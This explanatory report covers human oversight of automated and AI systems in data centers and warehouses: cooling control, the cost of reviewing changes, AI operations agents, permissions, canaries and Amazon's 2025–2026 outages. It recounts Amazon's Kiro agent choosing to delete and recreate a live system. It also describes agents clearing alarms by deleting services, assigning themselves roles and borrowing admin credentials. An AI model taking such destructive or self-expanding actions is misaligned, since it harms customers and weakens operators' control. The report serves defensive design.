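| The system advises | Staffing software suggests moving two pickers to packing | Nothing changes |
| It acts after approval | An AI agent prepares a change to a server's configuration, and an engineer clicks to apply it | Nothing changes |
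| It acts unless someone vetoes | The depot system announces that a trailer will move to another dock door in five minutes | The trailer moves |
| It acts freely within limits | Cooling software picks any water temperature between 7°C and 12°C | It has already acted |

A person is in the loop when the system only gives advice or needs their approval to act, and on the loop when they can veto what it does. When the system acts within limits, people decide beforehand by setting those limits, though someone may also watch the system and be able to stop it.

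People have more chance to catch an AI's mistake when they act on its advice than when they approve a change it has prepared, although nothing happens without a person in either case. A manager who takes advice has to carry it out and will often notice while doing so if it makes no sense, whereas an engineer can approve a prepared change with a click.

The last column is a good place to start. People will sometimes be asleep, up a ladder or busy with another alarm, so site managers should consider what happens if no one answers. If a cooling pump trips, the hall overheats while the software waits for an answer, but waiting does almost no harm when the software proposes taking a generator out of service for maintenance.

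Software can be built so that it never requests a water temperature above 12°C. But a limit on the result, such as keeping the air at every server below 27°C, depends on a forecast, and forecasts are sometimes wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws this distinction in its account of live cooling tests in two commercial buildings. Where air temperature matters, a site therefore also needs a separate thermometer that can trigger a response.

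### Four tests

Too little time can be reason enough not to give a decision to a person. Someone has to notice the problem, understand it, decide and act, and then the equipment takes time to respond. If harm would happen before then, waiting for approval only adds delay. A dispatcher with doubts about a load may have twenty minutes before the truck departs, but someone watching a robot head for a shelf has less than a second to stop it.

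The choice also depends on how easily someone can undo the action. An operator can reverse a one-degree change in water temperature within minutes. Deleting the only working set of network addresses is much harder to undo, as the AWS outage showed. A dispatcher can call a truck back, but the cost rises with every mile. Someone also has to notice the problem. A bad reordering rule might fill a warehouse with the wrong goods for weeks, even though any manager could have switched it off on the first day.

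The next test is how much a decision affects. A wrong instruction that would block one aisle if sent to a single robot can stop the whole warehouse if sent to the fleet. Sites can often limit what a decision affects, for example by letting software try a new setting in one server hall but requiring a person's approval before applying it to the others.

NVIDIA (2026) describes software for liquid-cooled data centers that scales its response to a coolant leak in a similar way. Operators write policies in advance based on the leak's location and the number of devices affected, starting from templates that range from one device to a whole building. A response may involve stopping computing jobs, isolating servers, cutting power and closing valves. A site could let the software shut down a single rack without approval but require a person to approve shutting down a room, provided the leak is slow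 enough to wait for a decision.

The last test is whether the person knows something the system does not. A technician may know that a contractor is working behind the racks, or a dispatcher may know that a customer refuses deliveries after six. Someone who approves a decision using only the numbers the software used adds much less. Sometimes it is better to give the software the missing fact than to ask a person to approve the decision.

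These tests can conflict. Cutting power to a battery room on fire is urgent, which is a reason not to wait for approval, but it is also drastic and hard to undo, which is a reason to have a person decide. In such cases people have to decide in advance. They can choose which readings justify cutting the power, require two independent detectors to agree, and have simple equipment make the cut.

### How fast a hall warms

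Cooling is a good case for putting a number on the time until harm. Suppose a server hall holds 5,000 cubic meters of air, the servers turn one megawatt of electricity into heat, and all cooling stops at once. A cubic meter of air weighs about 1.2 kg, and warming a kilogram of it by 1°C takes about 1,005 joules. Warming all of it by one degree therefore takes

5,000 × 1.2 × 1,005 ≈ 6 million joules.

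One megawatt is a million joules per second, so if only the air absorbs the heat, the hall warms by 1°C about every 6 seconds. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives 18°C to 30°C as the allowed range in most of the company's existing data centers. A hall that started at 24°C would pass 30°C after about 36 seconds.

Real halls warm more slowly because servers, racks, floors and walls also absorb heat, as does the cold water in the pipes for as long as backup power runs the pumps and fans. Suppose the hall also contains 20 tonnes of steel, which takes about 10 million joules to warm by a degree. The hall then warms by a degree every 16 seconds. Adding 20 tonnes of chilled water, which takes about 84 million joules per degree, stretches that to about 100 seconds. These figures slightly overstate the time available, since the air warms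 before the steel does and some racks always run hotter than the average.

Denser computing shortens the time further. The Uptime Institute, which studies and certifies data centers, asks operators each year about their most common rack density. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) put the average above 11 kilowatts per rack for the first time, and about one site in seven had some racks of 50 kilowatts or more. About 90 racks at 11 kilowatts use one megawatt. At 50 kilowatts each, they would produce 4.5 megawatts of heat, enough to warm the air by a degree every 1.3 seconds. Racks that dense usually need liquid cooling, and then the time depends mostly on the amount of coolant and whether its pumps still run.

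Now suppose the main chiller trips and recovery takes five steps, including opening a valve, starting a standby pump and starting the standby chiller. A technician needs two minutes to notice the alarm and find the right screen, then a minute to approve each step, so the last approval comes seven minutes after the alarm. By then, the hall with plenty of chilled water has warmed by about 4°C and the hall with only air and steel has warmed by 26°C. The standby chiller may need several more minutes to reach full output.

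A single approval for the whole sequence would save four minutes, and software that starts the sequence by itself would save all seven. The technician could use that time to find out why the chiller tripped and whether the standby is about to trip for the same reason.

### Google's cooling control

Google went from using AI for advice on data center cooling to giving it direct control in two years. Changing conditions make cooling equipment hard to run at its best (DeepMind, 2016). In 2016, Google and its AI lab, DeepMind, built a system that recommended settings, and operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. Google reported cutting cooling energy by up to 40%, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still treats that figure as the industry's best-known benchmark.

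In 2018 the software began to control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators suggested the change. They had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

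In the new system, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software then chose the combination that used the least energy while meeting its safety constraints, and sent it to the data center. It did this 288 times a day, far more often than a person could carefully check.

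One of the eight safeguards Gamble and Gao list is a confidence filter. The software estimates how likely each possible action is to be good and discards the doubtful ones. This works only if the estimate falls when conditions are unfamiliar, which does not always happen with learned models.

The remaining actions go through two checks. The cloud software checks them against the operators' list of constraints, and then the on-site control system checks them against its own constraints before it changes anything. An error in the cloud software alone therefore can't push the equipment past the local limits. Both checks could still pass a bad action if they relied on the same faulty sensor (a common-cause failure).

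Other safeguards apply once the AI is in control. The system continuously checks for broken constraints and, if it finds one, switches gradually to a neutral state so that the equipment doesn't jump from one setting to another. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication, with ordinary on-site rules as a backup. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take priority over the AI's.

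Only that last safeguard needs a person to act at the time. The others work unattended, though some depend on constraints that people wrote earlier. Google also limited the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in exchange for more safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Direct control was a reasonable choice for this job by the four tests. A poor setting mostly wastes electricity or warms the water slowly, the next round can correct it five minutes later, and the local limits cap the damage. The software had also learned things the operators had not. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, said he was amazed when it used winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. An operator who had to approve that step might well have refused it.

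The same five-minute cycle makes this software too slow for an emergency. If the air alone absorbed the heat, the hall in the example would warm by 50°C in that time. Whatever a site normally uses to save energy, it needs fast local controls to handle a chiller trip.

Google measured the savings in electricity used per unit of cooling, compared with performance before AI control. They started at 12% when direct control began and reached about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to the training set growing from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But their graph shows a trailing twelve-month figure for a system that had run for less than a year. They don't explain what data filled the rest of the window, so part of the rise may come from older months dropping out.

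The drop from 40% to 30% also does not mean that direct control worked less well than advice, because the 2016 figure was a maximum, the 2018 figure was an average, and the two systems worked within different limits. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, a 2026 paper, notes that Lazic and colleagues criticized the 40% claim in 2018, partly because others could not reproduce it.

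### Cooling software in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear whether Google still runs its cooling this way. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, a page with figures for 2025, reports an average power usage effectiveness of 1.09 but doesn't mention AI control of cooling. Power usage effectiveness is the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so 1.09 means that cooling and everything else add 9%. Even if cooling accounted for all of that 9%, cutting it by 30% would save less than 3% of the computing energy. The average in Uptime's 2026 survey was 1.52, so ordinary sites have much more to gain.

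In 2021 Meta let a program directly control one setting at a pilot site, the amount of air that fans supply to the servers. The program was trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and learns from the results. Meta trained it in a simulator because trial and error in a live data center could overheat equipment. The allowed ranges for temperature and humidity stayed fixed. Over the next couple of years, the program cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and Meta reports that temperatures never left the permitted range.

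According to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the company has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centers. Most of its newest AI data centers use liquid cooling, so the results may not apply to them.

Equinix, which rents out data center space, uses a learned model to make small changes to the temperature and humidity of its airflow at several sites. Every change passes through a gateway that rejects anything outside safe operating limits and reports the rejection to the model. At a site in Frankfurt, the system saved 900 megawatt-hours a year, or about 100 kilowatts on average, according to Benitez (2026) in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*.

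Benitez also says that dashboards are dead because workers don't have time to look at them. This is a good argument for automatic control, but a bad sign for systems that rely on people to veto the software's decisions. If nobody looks at the screen, nobody will object, so software that acts unless someone objects needs limits good enough for it to run unsupervised.

There is some evidence that hard limits work better than training a model to be careful. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a cooling controller that first learned by imitation and then had its actions corrected before they took effect. It broke temperature limits far less often than controllers that had only learned from penalties for overheating. Because the controllers also differed in how they were trained, the correction step may account for only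 part of the improvement.

Sites can also move from advice to control in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulated test environment for liquid cooling, proposes a "shadow mode" in which the AI makes decisions from live data, but a computer records them without carrying them out. Engineers then compare these decisions with what the existing controls did. This is an easy way to apply the last of the four tests, because engineers can ask who was right whenever there is a disagreement. If the technicians were repeatedly right because they knew about maintenance work, the software needs the maintenance calendar or the technicians need a veto.

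Outside the largest companies, evidence from live sites is still limited. In April 2026, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, a paper on digital twins, described learned control in full-scale data centers as at an early stage. Meta's rollout suggests that control of fan speeds is now past that stage, though control of the rest of the plant may not be. The paper also cites Zhan and colleagues (2025), who reported energy savings of 14% to 21% in a working data center.

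### What operators would allow

Most operators are more cautious than Google or Meta. In its 2026 survey, Uptime asked owners and operators about the benefits of AI in data center operations. Of the 618 who answered, 52% chose better facility efficiency, down from 58% of 633 respondents in 2025. Only 40% chose a lower risk of human error, down from 51%.

Uptime also asked respondents which tasks they would trust to an AI system adequately trained on past data. It received 630 answers in 2025 and 613 in 2026.

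| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures and similar documents | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling settings within set ranges | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

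People trust the software less as it moves from advising to acting. This order roughly fits the four tests, since a badly ranked alarm does less damage than a wrong change to the power equipment. But fewer than a third would let AI adjust cooling within set ranges, even though Google, Meta and Equinix have done something close to this with good reported results.

Donnellan and colleagues suspect that reports of AI errors in other businesses explain some of the caution. Few operators have used AI made for data centers, and those who have tend not to share the results. The question also didn't specify a kind of AI, so one person may have pictured a chatbot and another a cooling controller. The smaller changes in the table, such as the rise from 14% to 16%, could easily be chance. The fall from 51% to 40% is too large to be chance, although a different mix of respondents could explain part of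 it.

### People as a cause of outages

Any plan to have people make more of these decisions should account for how often human error contributes to failures. For *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) asked operators how much human error had contributed to their significant, serious or severe outages over the past three years. Of 220 respondents, 92% thought it had contributed, and they were split almost evenly over whether its role was minor, moderate or major. In a follow-up question with 199 answers, 59% named staff who failed to follow procedures and 36% named incorrect procedures.

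In late 2025, someone made a procedural error during maintenance at a CyrusOne data center used by CME, which operates large financial exchanges. A chiller failed, and the outage disrupted trading around the world for 11 hours. Since human error caused this failure, involving more people seems like an odd way to protect chillers.

The 92% is based on a definition of human error broad enough to include many failures of automation, though. Uptime generally treats human error as a contributing factor, not as the root cause of an outage. If a generator fails to start because of a maintenance mistake, Uptime usually classifies the outage under power. If a software update contains a bug, someone could still blame the people who failed to catch it. If an AI shut down a hall because an engineer had typed the wrong limit, that would probably count as human error too.

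The figure also leaves out outages that people prevented, such as when a technician notices a strange noise and acts in time. Uptime keeps a confidential database of incidents, many of them near misses, but excludes near misses from this analysis. Nor does the figure show how often software would have failed in the same situations. Among 74 respondents who had had major outages from IT systems or software, 53% blamed software or firmware faults and 51% blamed configuration and change management. The difference is only one or two people, but these results hardly suggest that software is the safe choice. Data Centre Solutions' *Uptime publishes Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* says more automation can cause "different classes of problems".

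Still, much of the objection is right. Most of the errors people named were mistakes in carrying out work, such as skipping a step or installing something badly. Software is often better at repeating a fixed sequence, so a site that automates its chiller restart probably removes more errors than it adds, even if its technicians slowly lose the skill of doing it by hand. Better procedures may also help. In the 2026 survey, 89% of respondents who had had an outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it, though that is easier to see afterward.

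The objection is weaker against a person who checks a proposed change, because the harm has to get past both the software and the reviewer. The question is whether the reviewer catches enough to justify the mistakes and delays that come with reviewing. Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 changes and one of them is harmful. An engineer catches harmful changes 60% of the time and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones, or about 20. Each wrong rejection costs $100 in delay and each review costs $2 in wages, so the total is

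20 × $100 + 1,000 × $2 = $4,000.

Approval is worth that only if

0.6 × (cost of the harmful change) > $4,000,

or in other words if the harmful change would cost more than about $6,700. A poor cooling setting inside tight limits might waste $200 of electricity, so approving each one would lose money. A wrong change to the power equipment could take down a hall. In Uptime's 2026 survey, 71% of the 77 respondents who estimated the cost of a significant or worse outage put it at $100,000 or more. Approval is clearly worth it there.

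The result depends heavily on the assumed 60%. If the engineer approves nearly everything without checking it and catches only one harmful change in twenty, a harmful change has to cost at least $80,000 before the reviews pay for themselves.

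## Limiting what AI agents can change

AI agents now repair and reconfigure computing services, including the kind that warehouses and truck depots rely on. Requiring a person's approval is a weak safeguard if the reviewer catches only one harmful change in twenty. A company can do a good deal to limit the damage before review, and more to contain it if the reviewer approves a harmful change.

### How an agent repairs a service

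Microsoft sells an AI agent, Azure SRE Agent, for site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping online services running. In Microsoft's training exercise *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent*, students deliberately break a product catalog so that its program loses an authorization it needs and starts returning errors. The agent detects the errors, investigates, explains the cause and proposes a repair. After a person approves the repair, the agent carries it out and checks that the catalog works again. A warehouse's stock lookup could fail in the same way, and the pickers would know only that their scanners had stopped returning results.

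AWS offers a similar product, DevOps Agent, which investigates incidents by itself and suggests fixes. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals already use agents to diagnose outages and that 56% can't measure the quality of the agents' output.

In tests, agents are better at finding faults than at fixing them. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tested ten methods with two underlying language models over a long stretch of operation with noisy alarms and overlapping faults. The best combination scored 41.3 out of 100. The agents often located the fault but rarely repaired it in time as the load grew.

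An agent can also clear an alarm harmfully, for example by deleting the service that produces the errors. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) sets 20 repair tasks in real open-source software running under steady load, and checks whether the system stays stable and whether the repair was safe. An attempt took 68 steps on average. Most steps in an investigation only read information, so a reviewer can usually skip them and look at the few that change something.

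*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes an agent that turns each successful repair into a reusable procedure. It resolved recurring faults up to 2.1 times as fast as an agent with no memory. An engineer could review each procedure once, instead of every time the agent uses it. The danger is that a procedure may become outdated when the service changes.

### The agent's own identity

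An agent needs an account before it can change anything. If it has its own account, engineers can give it fewer permissions than a person has, see in the logs what it did, and shut it off without locking out a colleague. If it works through an engineer's account, it can do everything that engineer can.

Microsoft uses permissions to determine whether an agent can reach a server or database at all, and a separate setting, called the run mode, to determine whether it has to ask before acting. Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review mode for production systems (the live ones that customers or workers use). In this mode a person approves or denies each proposed action, whereas in Autonomous mode the agent acts at once and reports afterward.

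Of these two controls, permissions matter more, because they still limit the agent when somebody picks the wrong mode or approves without reading. According to Microsoft, the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, limited only by its account's permissions. One of Microsoft's example commands assigns roles, which grant permissions. An agent that can run this command on its own account can give itself more access, so permission to assign roles should almost always stay with people.

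An agent can also get around these limits by borrowing an administrator's permissions. If a read-only agent needs to restart a service, Microsoft lets it ask an administrator to lend their credentials for that one operation. This is better than giving the agent broad permissions permanently. But for that operation, the agent is limited only by the administrator's own permissions, and an administrator who gets the request at three in the morning, with an alarm sounding, is likely to approve it. AWS puts the permissions for operator-approved changes in a separate policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), so a customer can withhold them from an agent that only investigates.

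A November 2026 survey by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software and benefits when customers worry about these problems, suggests many companies haven't got this far. It covered 2,800 security executives and practitioners in 10 countries, according to *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026). Of these, 73% said agents could modify code, the pipelines that deliver it or production systems, and 53% said the logs recorded agents' activity under a developer's identity. Two in five couldn't reconstruct what an agent had done. Replacing or revoking a compromised credential took 2.5 days on average, a long delay if a company needs to do that to stop an agent.

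The questions were about software development, so the answers may not describe an agent that adjusts a warehouse's servers. Some of the terms were also very broad. For example, 99% of respondents reported using agents for "autonomous or semiautonomous" actions, which could include a tool that suggests a line of code and waits for a person to respond. The logging figure is harder to dismiss, because respondents have little reason to falsely report a shared login.

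### A preview, then a second person

Before a change runs, ordinary software can work out what it would create, alter and delete. This preview should come from the tool that will apply the change, because the agent's own description may contain the same mistake as its plan. For example, an agent might report that it will "refresh the environment to clear a stuck setting". That could mean altering one setting or deleting 14 servers and creating 14 new ones, and the preview would show which.

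Software can check the preview of a change against a fixed rule before anyone reads it. For instance, it can block every deletion in a live system and pass everything else along. The software has to check again when the change takes effect, because the first check may be out of date by then, as happened in the October 2025 AWS outage.

Someone other than the engineer who gave the agent the job should approve the agent's changes. That engineer wants the problem gone and has probably accepted the agent's explanation of it. A second person who knows the service may ask why fixing a stuck setting requires 14 new servers.

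Many organizations do not require a second approval. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, only 37% enforced manual security reviews. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that reviewers may approve a change before anyone has inspected the other software it depends on.

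### A small share first, and a cap on speed

A bad change that passes review does less harm if it reaches only a few machines. Engineers call the first group of machines to get a change a canary. Suppose a service runs on 10,000 servers and handles 10,000 requests a second, of which 0.1% normally fail. An agent applies a new setting to 100 servers and waits ten minutes. Those servers handle 60,000 requests in that time, so about 60 should fail. If 600 fail, software can undo the change without waiting for a person's approval. Customers will have had 540 extra errors, compared with 54,000 if the agent had changed every server at once.

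A canary misses small harms. If the setting raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, about 66 requests fail instead of 60, but chance alone moves the count by about 8 either way. A ten-minute canary also misses faults that take a day to appear, such as a slow memory leak. And some changes can't be tried on a small share first. A company has one set of login rules and one main database address, so a change to either affects everybody.

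The cap on speed limits how far a change can spread before someone stops it:

machines changed = machines per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop).

If a cap limits AI agents to changing 20 servers a minute, and staff need 10 minutes to notice a problem and another 15 to stop the rollout, a bad change reaches 500 of the 10,000 servers. Without a cap, it could reach all of them before the first alarm. The control plane has to enforce the cap on all agents' changes combined. Otherwise, ten agents could each stay under the limit while together changing 200 servers a minute.

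A cap also slows good changes. At 20 servers a minute, an urgent security fix would take more than eight hours to reach every server. Someone on duty, but not the agent, should be able to raise the cap for a named change.

AWS's *Document history* shows that the company has applied some of these ideas to its own agent. On December 2, 2026, it added instructions for repair plans that run one stage at a time, with ways to stop a plan and roll back its changes. A person can check the result of the first stage before the second begins, which is easier than predicting that result in advance.

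### Tested reversal

Undoing an agent's change is the last safeguard, and the easiest to assume will work without checking. Restoring an old setting may take seconds, but restoring a deleted database requires a copy, enough working servers to load it on and someone who knows how long the loading takes. If the copy is from midnight and the deletion happens at noon, the warehouse loses its record of twelve hours of stock movements and sends pickers to empty bins.

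A company can test whether it is able to undo an agent's changes by practicing on a spare system, with the same account and tools it would use in a real incident. The test should include a case in which the bad change has broken the normal login. The agent's account shouldn't have permission to delete backups, because losing them could make a bad change impossible to undo.

### The Kiro incident

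Several of these safeguards seem to have been missing in a December 2025 incident that Amazon and the Financial Times describe very differently. In February 2026 the newspaper reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes to an AWS system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The interruption affected part of mainland China.

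The newspaper also reported that AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and was tracking adoption closely.

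Amazon replied in a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected one service in one of 39 regions. That service, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the event. It called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

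By Amazon's account, the missing safeguard was narrow permissions, while the newspaper's account points to a second person's approval and separate permissions for the agent. The two accounts conflict less than the tone of the reply implies, since both describe an agent working with an engineer's excessive access. Amazon afterward made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that a badly configured role was not the only fault.

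Amazon is right that a role like that is dangerous whoever uses it. The role made the deletion possible, but it doesn't explain why the agent judged deletion to be a good repair, and an engineer working by hand might have hesitated before deleting a live system. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures, so outsiders can't check. Even at the same error rate, an agent that makes five times as many changes as an engineer makes five times as many mistakes.

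Neither account covers the other safeguards. Quinn's harsh and openly partisan critique, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), describes the action as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, the AWS tool that builds systems from written templates. CloudFormation can preview which parts it will replace, but it is unknown whether anyone looked at a preview. A canary would have helped only if the service had been split into several environments. The thirteen-hour recovery suggests that nobody had a quick, tested way to restore the service.

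The Financial Times also reported that several employees had confirmed a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its post then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore appears to accept that there was a second incident, but to dispute which part of the company it happened in.

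### What Amazon required in March 2026

Within two weeks of that exchange, on March 2, Amazon's shopping site showed customers wrong delivery times during an outage and reportedly lost 120,000 orders. It reportedly lost another 6.3 million in an outage on March 5. Internal documents attribute the larger outage to a change that someone deployed without the formal documentation and approval process, according to NDTV, citing Business Insider.

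Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's stores, wrote a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change, according to the Financial Times' account of the note in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false, and it specifically denied the senior sign-off requirement to Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

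There is better evidence for a different rule, which Amazon's post does not mention. Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. For each change, engineers had to get two reviewers, record the change in an approval tool and pass automated checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The reported rule applies to any change to those systems, whether or not AI was involved. Amazon's denial would therefore be accurate about rules aimed at AI, but would omit that approval had become stricter for everyone working on those systems. Whether the senior sign-off ever took effect remains disputed.

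AI's part in the outages is disputed too. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and that a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" had been deleted from the later one. Amazon says that one incident involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

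Amazon concludes that the cause was unrelated to AI. The case is still awkward for anyone who relies on people to check AI, because the tool only gave advice and a person had to act on it, yet that person followed bad advice. Better permissions for the agent wouldn't have prevented this, though a second reviewer or a canary might have. *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, Briefly's extract from a Business Insider article, suggests that both protections were weak, since two-person approval was sometimes absent or bypassed and control planes lacked safeguards against changes that spread widely.

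### Four hundred changes a day

Requiring approval for everything sounds cautious, but it takes a lot of people. Suppose agents propose 400 changes a day and each takes six minutes to review properly:

400 × 6 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours.

If AI agents propose 400 changes a day and each takes six minutes to review, reviewing them all would take five people working full eight-hour days, with no time for other work. A rule like Amazon's, which requires two reviewers for each change, would take ten. If the company assigns one person instead, that person has 72 seconds per change. The approvals will still appear in the log, but someone checking it won't be able to tell that the reviewer had no time to read the changes.

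In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 82% of respondents also said AI-driven development had increased the number of infrastructure updates reaching their cloud systems, and 39% said business pressure to release quickly was an obstacle to fixing security problems before release.

Even five full-time reviewers would probably become less careful over time, because the work is monotonous and harmful changes are rare. If one change in 1,000 is harmful, 400 changes a day would include a harmful one every two and a half days. Each reviewer would check 80 changes a day and see a harmful one about every twelve working days, after roughly a thousand good ones.

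### Automation bias

People tend to accept a system's wrong advice even when they know enough to reject it, which psychologists call automation bias. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in the advice and know the right answer.

A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had taken a course on using AI, which included checking its output. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model, but one group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The errors evidently misled some doctors despite their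 training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

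How a company organizes reviews also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, a 2025 experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an image-labeling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them, probably because finding an error gave them more work. The same could easily happen to an engineer who has to make the repair by hand after rejecting an agent's change. A company can avoid this by sending the rejected change back to the agent or to another engineer.

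None of these experiments involved engineers reviewing server changes. A line that begins with "delete" is easier to judge than a shadow on a mammogram, and the reviewer can check the advice against a preview. But the planted errors were frequent, whereas a real queue may go two weeks without a harmful change. The 60% catch rate assumed earlier for a careful engineer therefore looks high for routine approvals, and more reasonable when the engineer has only a few unusual changes to review and time to think about them.

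### Which changes deserve a person's attention

In its reset, Amazon was probably right to choose changes by the system they could damage rather than by whether AI had helped write them. Two of the four tests for giving a decision to a person, reversibility and reach, decide most cases here, because the other safeguards handle small, reversible changes better than a tired reviewer does.

| Proposed change | Who or what should decide |
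|---|---|
| Restart one of many identical servers | The agent, under the cap on speed |
| A new setting that can start on 1% of machines | The agent, with automatic withdrawal if errors rise |
| A setting whose harm would take days to show | A person, before it goes beyond the first group |
| Deleting or replacing a live system or its data | Two people, after a successful test of the restore |
| Login rules, network addresses or anything else shared by the whole site | A person who knows what depends on it, with a fresh check as the change takes effect |
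| Permissions, backups, alarms or the cap itself | A person, with no route for the agent to make the change alone |

The changes in the last row are easy to overlook because they often look like routine maintenance. Silencing a noisy alarm breaks nothing that day, but it weakens the protection against every later change the agent makes.

If this sorting leaves 40 of the 400 daily changes for people, reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes about 13 hours, which two people can cover in a working day. Each change gets more than three times as much attention as it would if people had to review all 400. The other 360 depend on the permissions, canaries and caps, so engineers have to maintain and test those as seriously as they would train a reviewer. A second AI model could also screen the 360, and Treadwell's plans included "agentic safeguards" alongside fixed rules. A second model would add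 less protection if it were the same as the first or relied on the same outdated wiki.

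## Letting managers override the system's instructions

An engineer reviewing an AI agent's change sees it before it takes effect. A warehouse manager may get new staffing instructions every three minutes, but can see the workers and packages and decide that the software is wrong. Amazon's managers have overridden the software often enough that the company has planned to limit the practice. Field experiments at other companies found that such overrides sometimes make money and sometimes lose it, and the results give some idea of how to tell the profitable ones from the rest.

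### Amazon's staffing software

Business Insider described the software in June and July 2026, working from internal Amazon documents and staff messages. The main tool, Full Facility Load Balancing, forecasts package volumes, recalculates about every three minutes how many people each part of a warehouse needs, and recommends moving workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. For example, if it forecasts 600 packages an hour in an area where eight people are working and each handles 100, it recommends moving two of them elsewhere.

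The pilot covers Container Build, the job of loading packages into outbound carts (Drecksler, 2026, *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time*). According to its documents, Amazon aimed to bring the tool to all its robotics-enabled fulfillment centers in North America within the year. A related system, DOPLERS, calculates staffing plans, and another automatically records when support workers sign in, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻*).

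According to the documents, load balancing could save nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the projected savings seem to include an hour's pay for every hour saved. But moving a worker to a busier area saves Amazon money only if it then schedules fewer hours or sends people home early. Amazon replied that the figures were inaccurate and came from hypothetical models, and that managers stay in charge while the tool gives them faster information.

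### Why managers overrode it

Managers ignored the recommendations, asked engineers to turn off the automatic controls and found ways around them, so automation bias was evidently not the problem here. Amazon had also begun to test enforcement, in which the software's staffing limits apply whether or not the manager agrees. Soon after the first test, one manager asked for enforcement to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended it within minutes.

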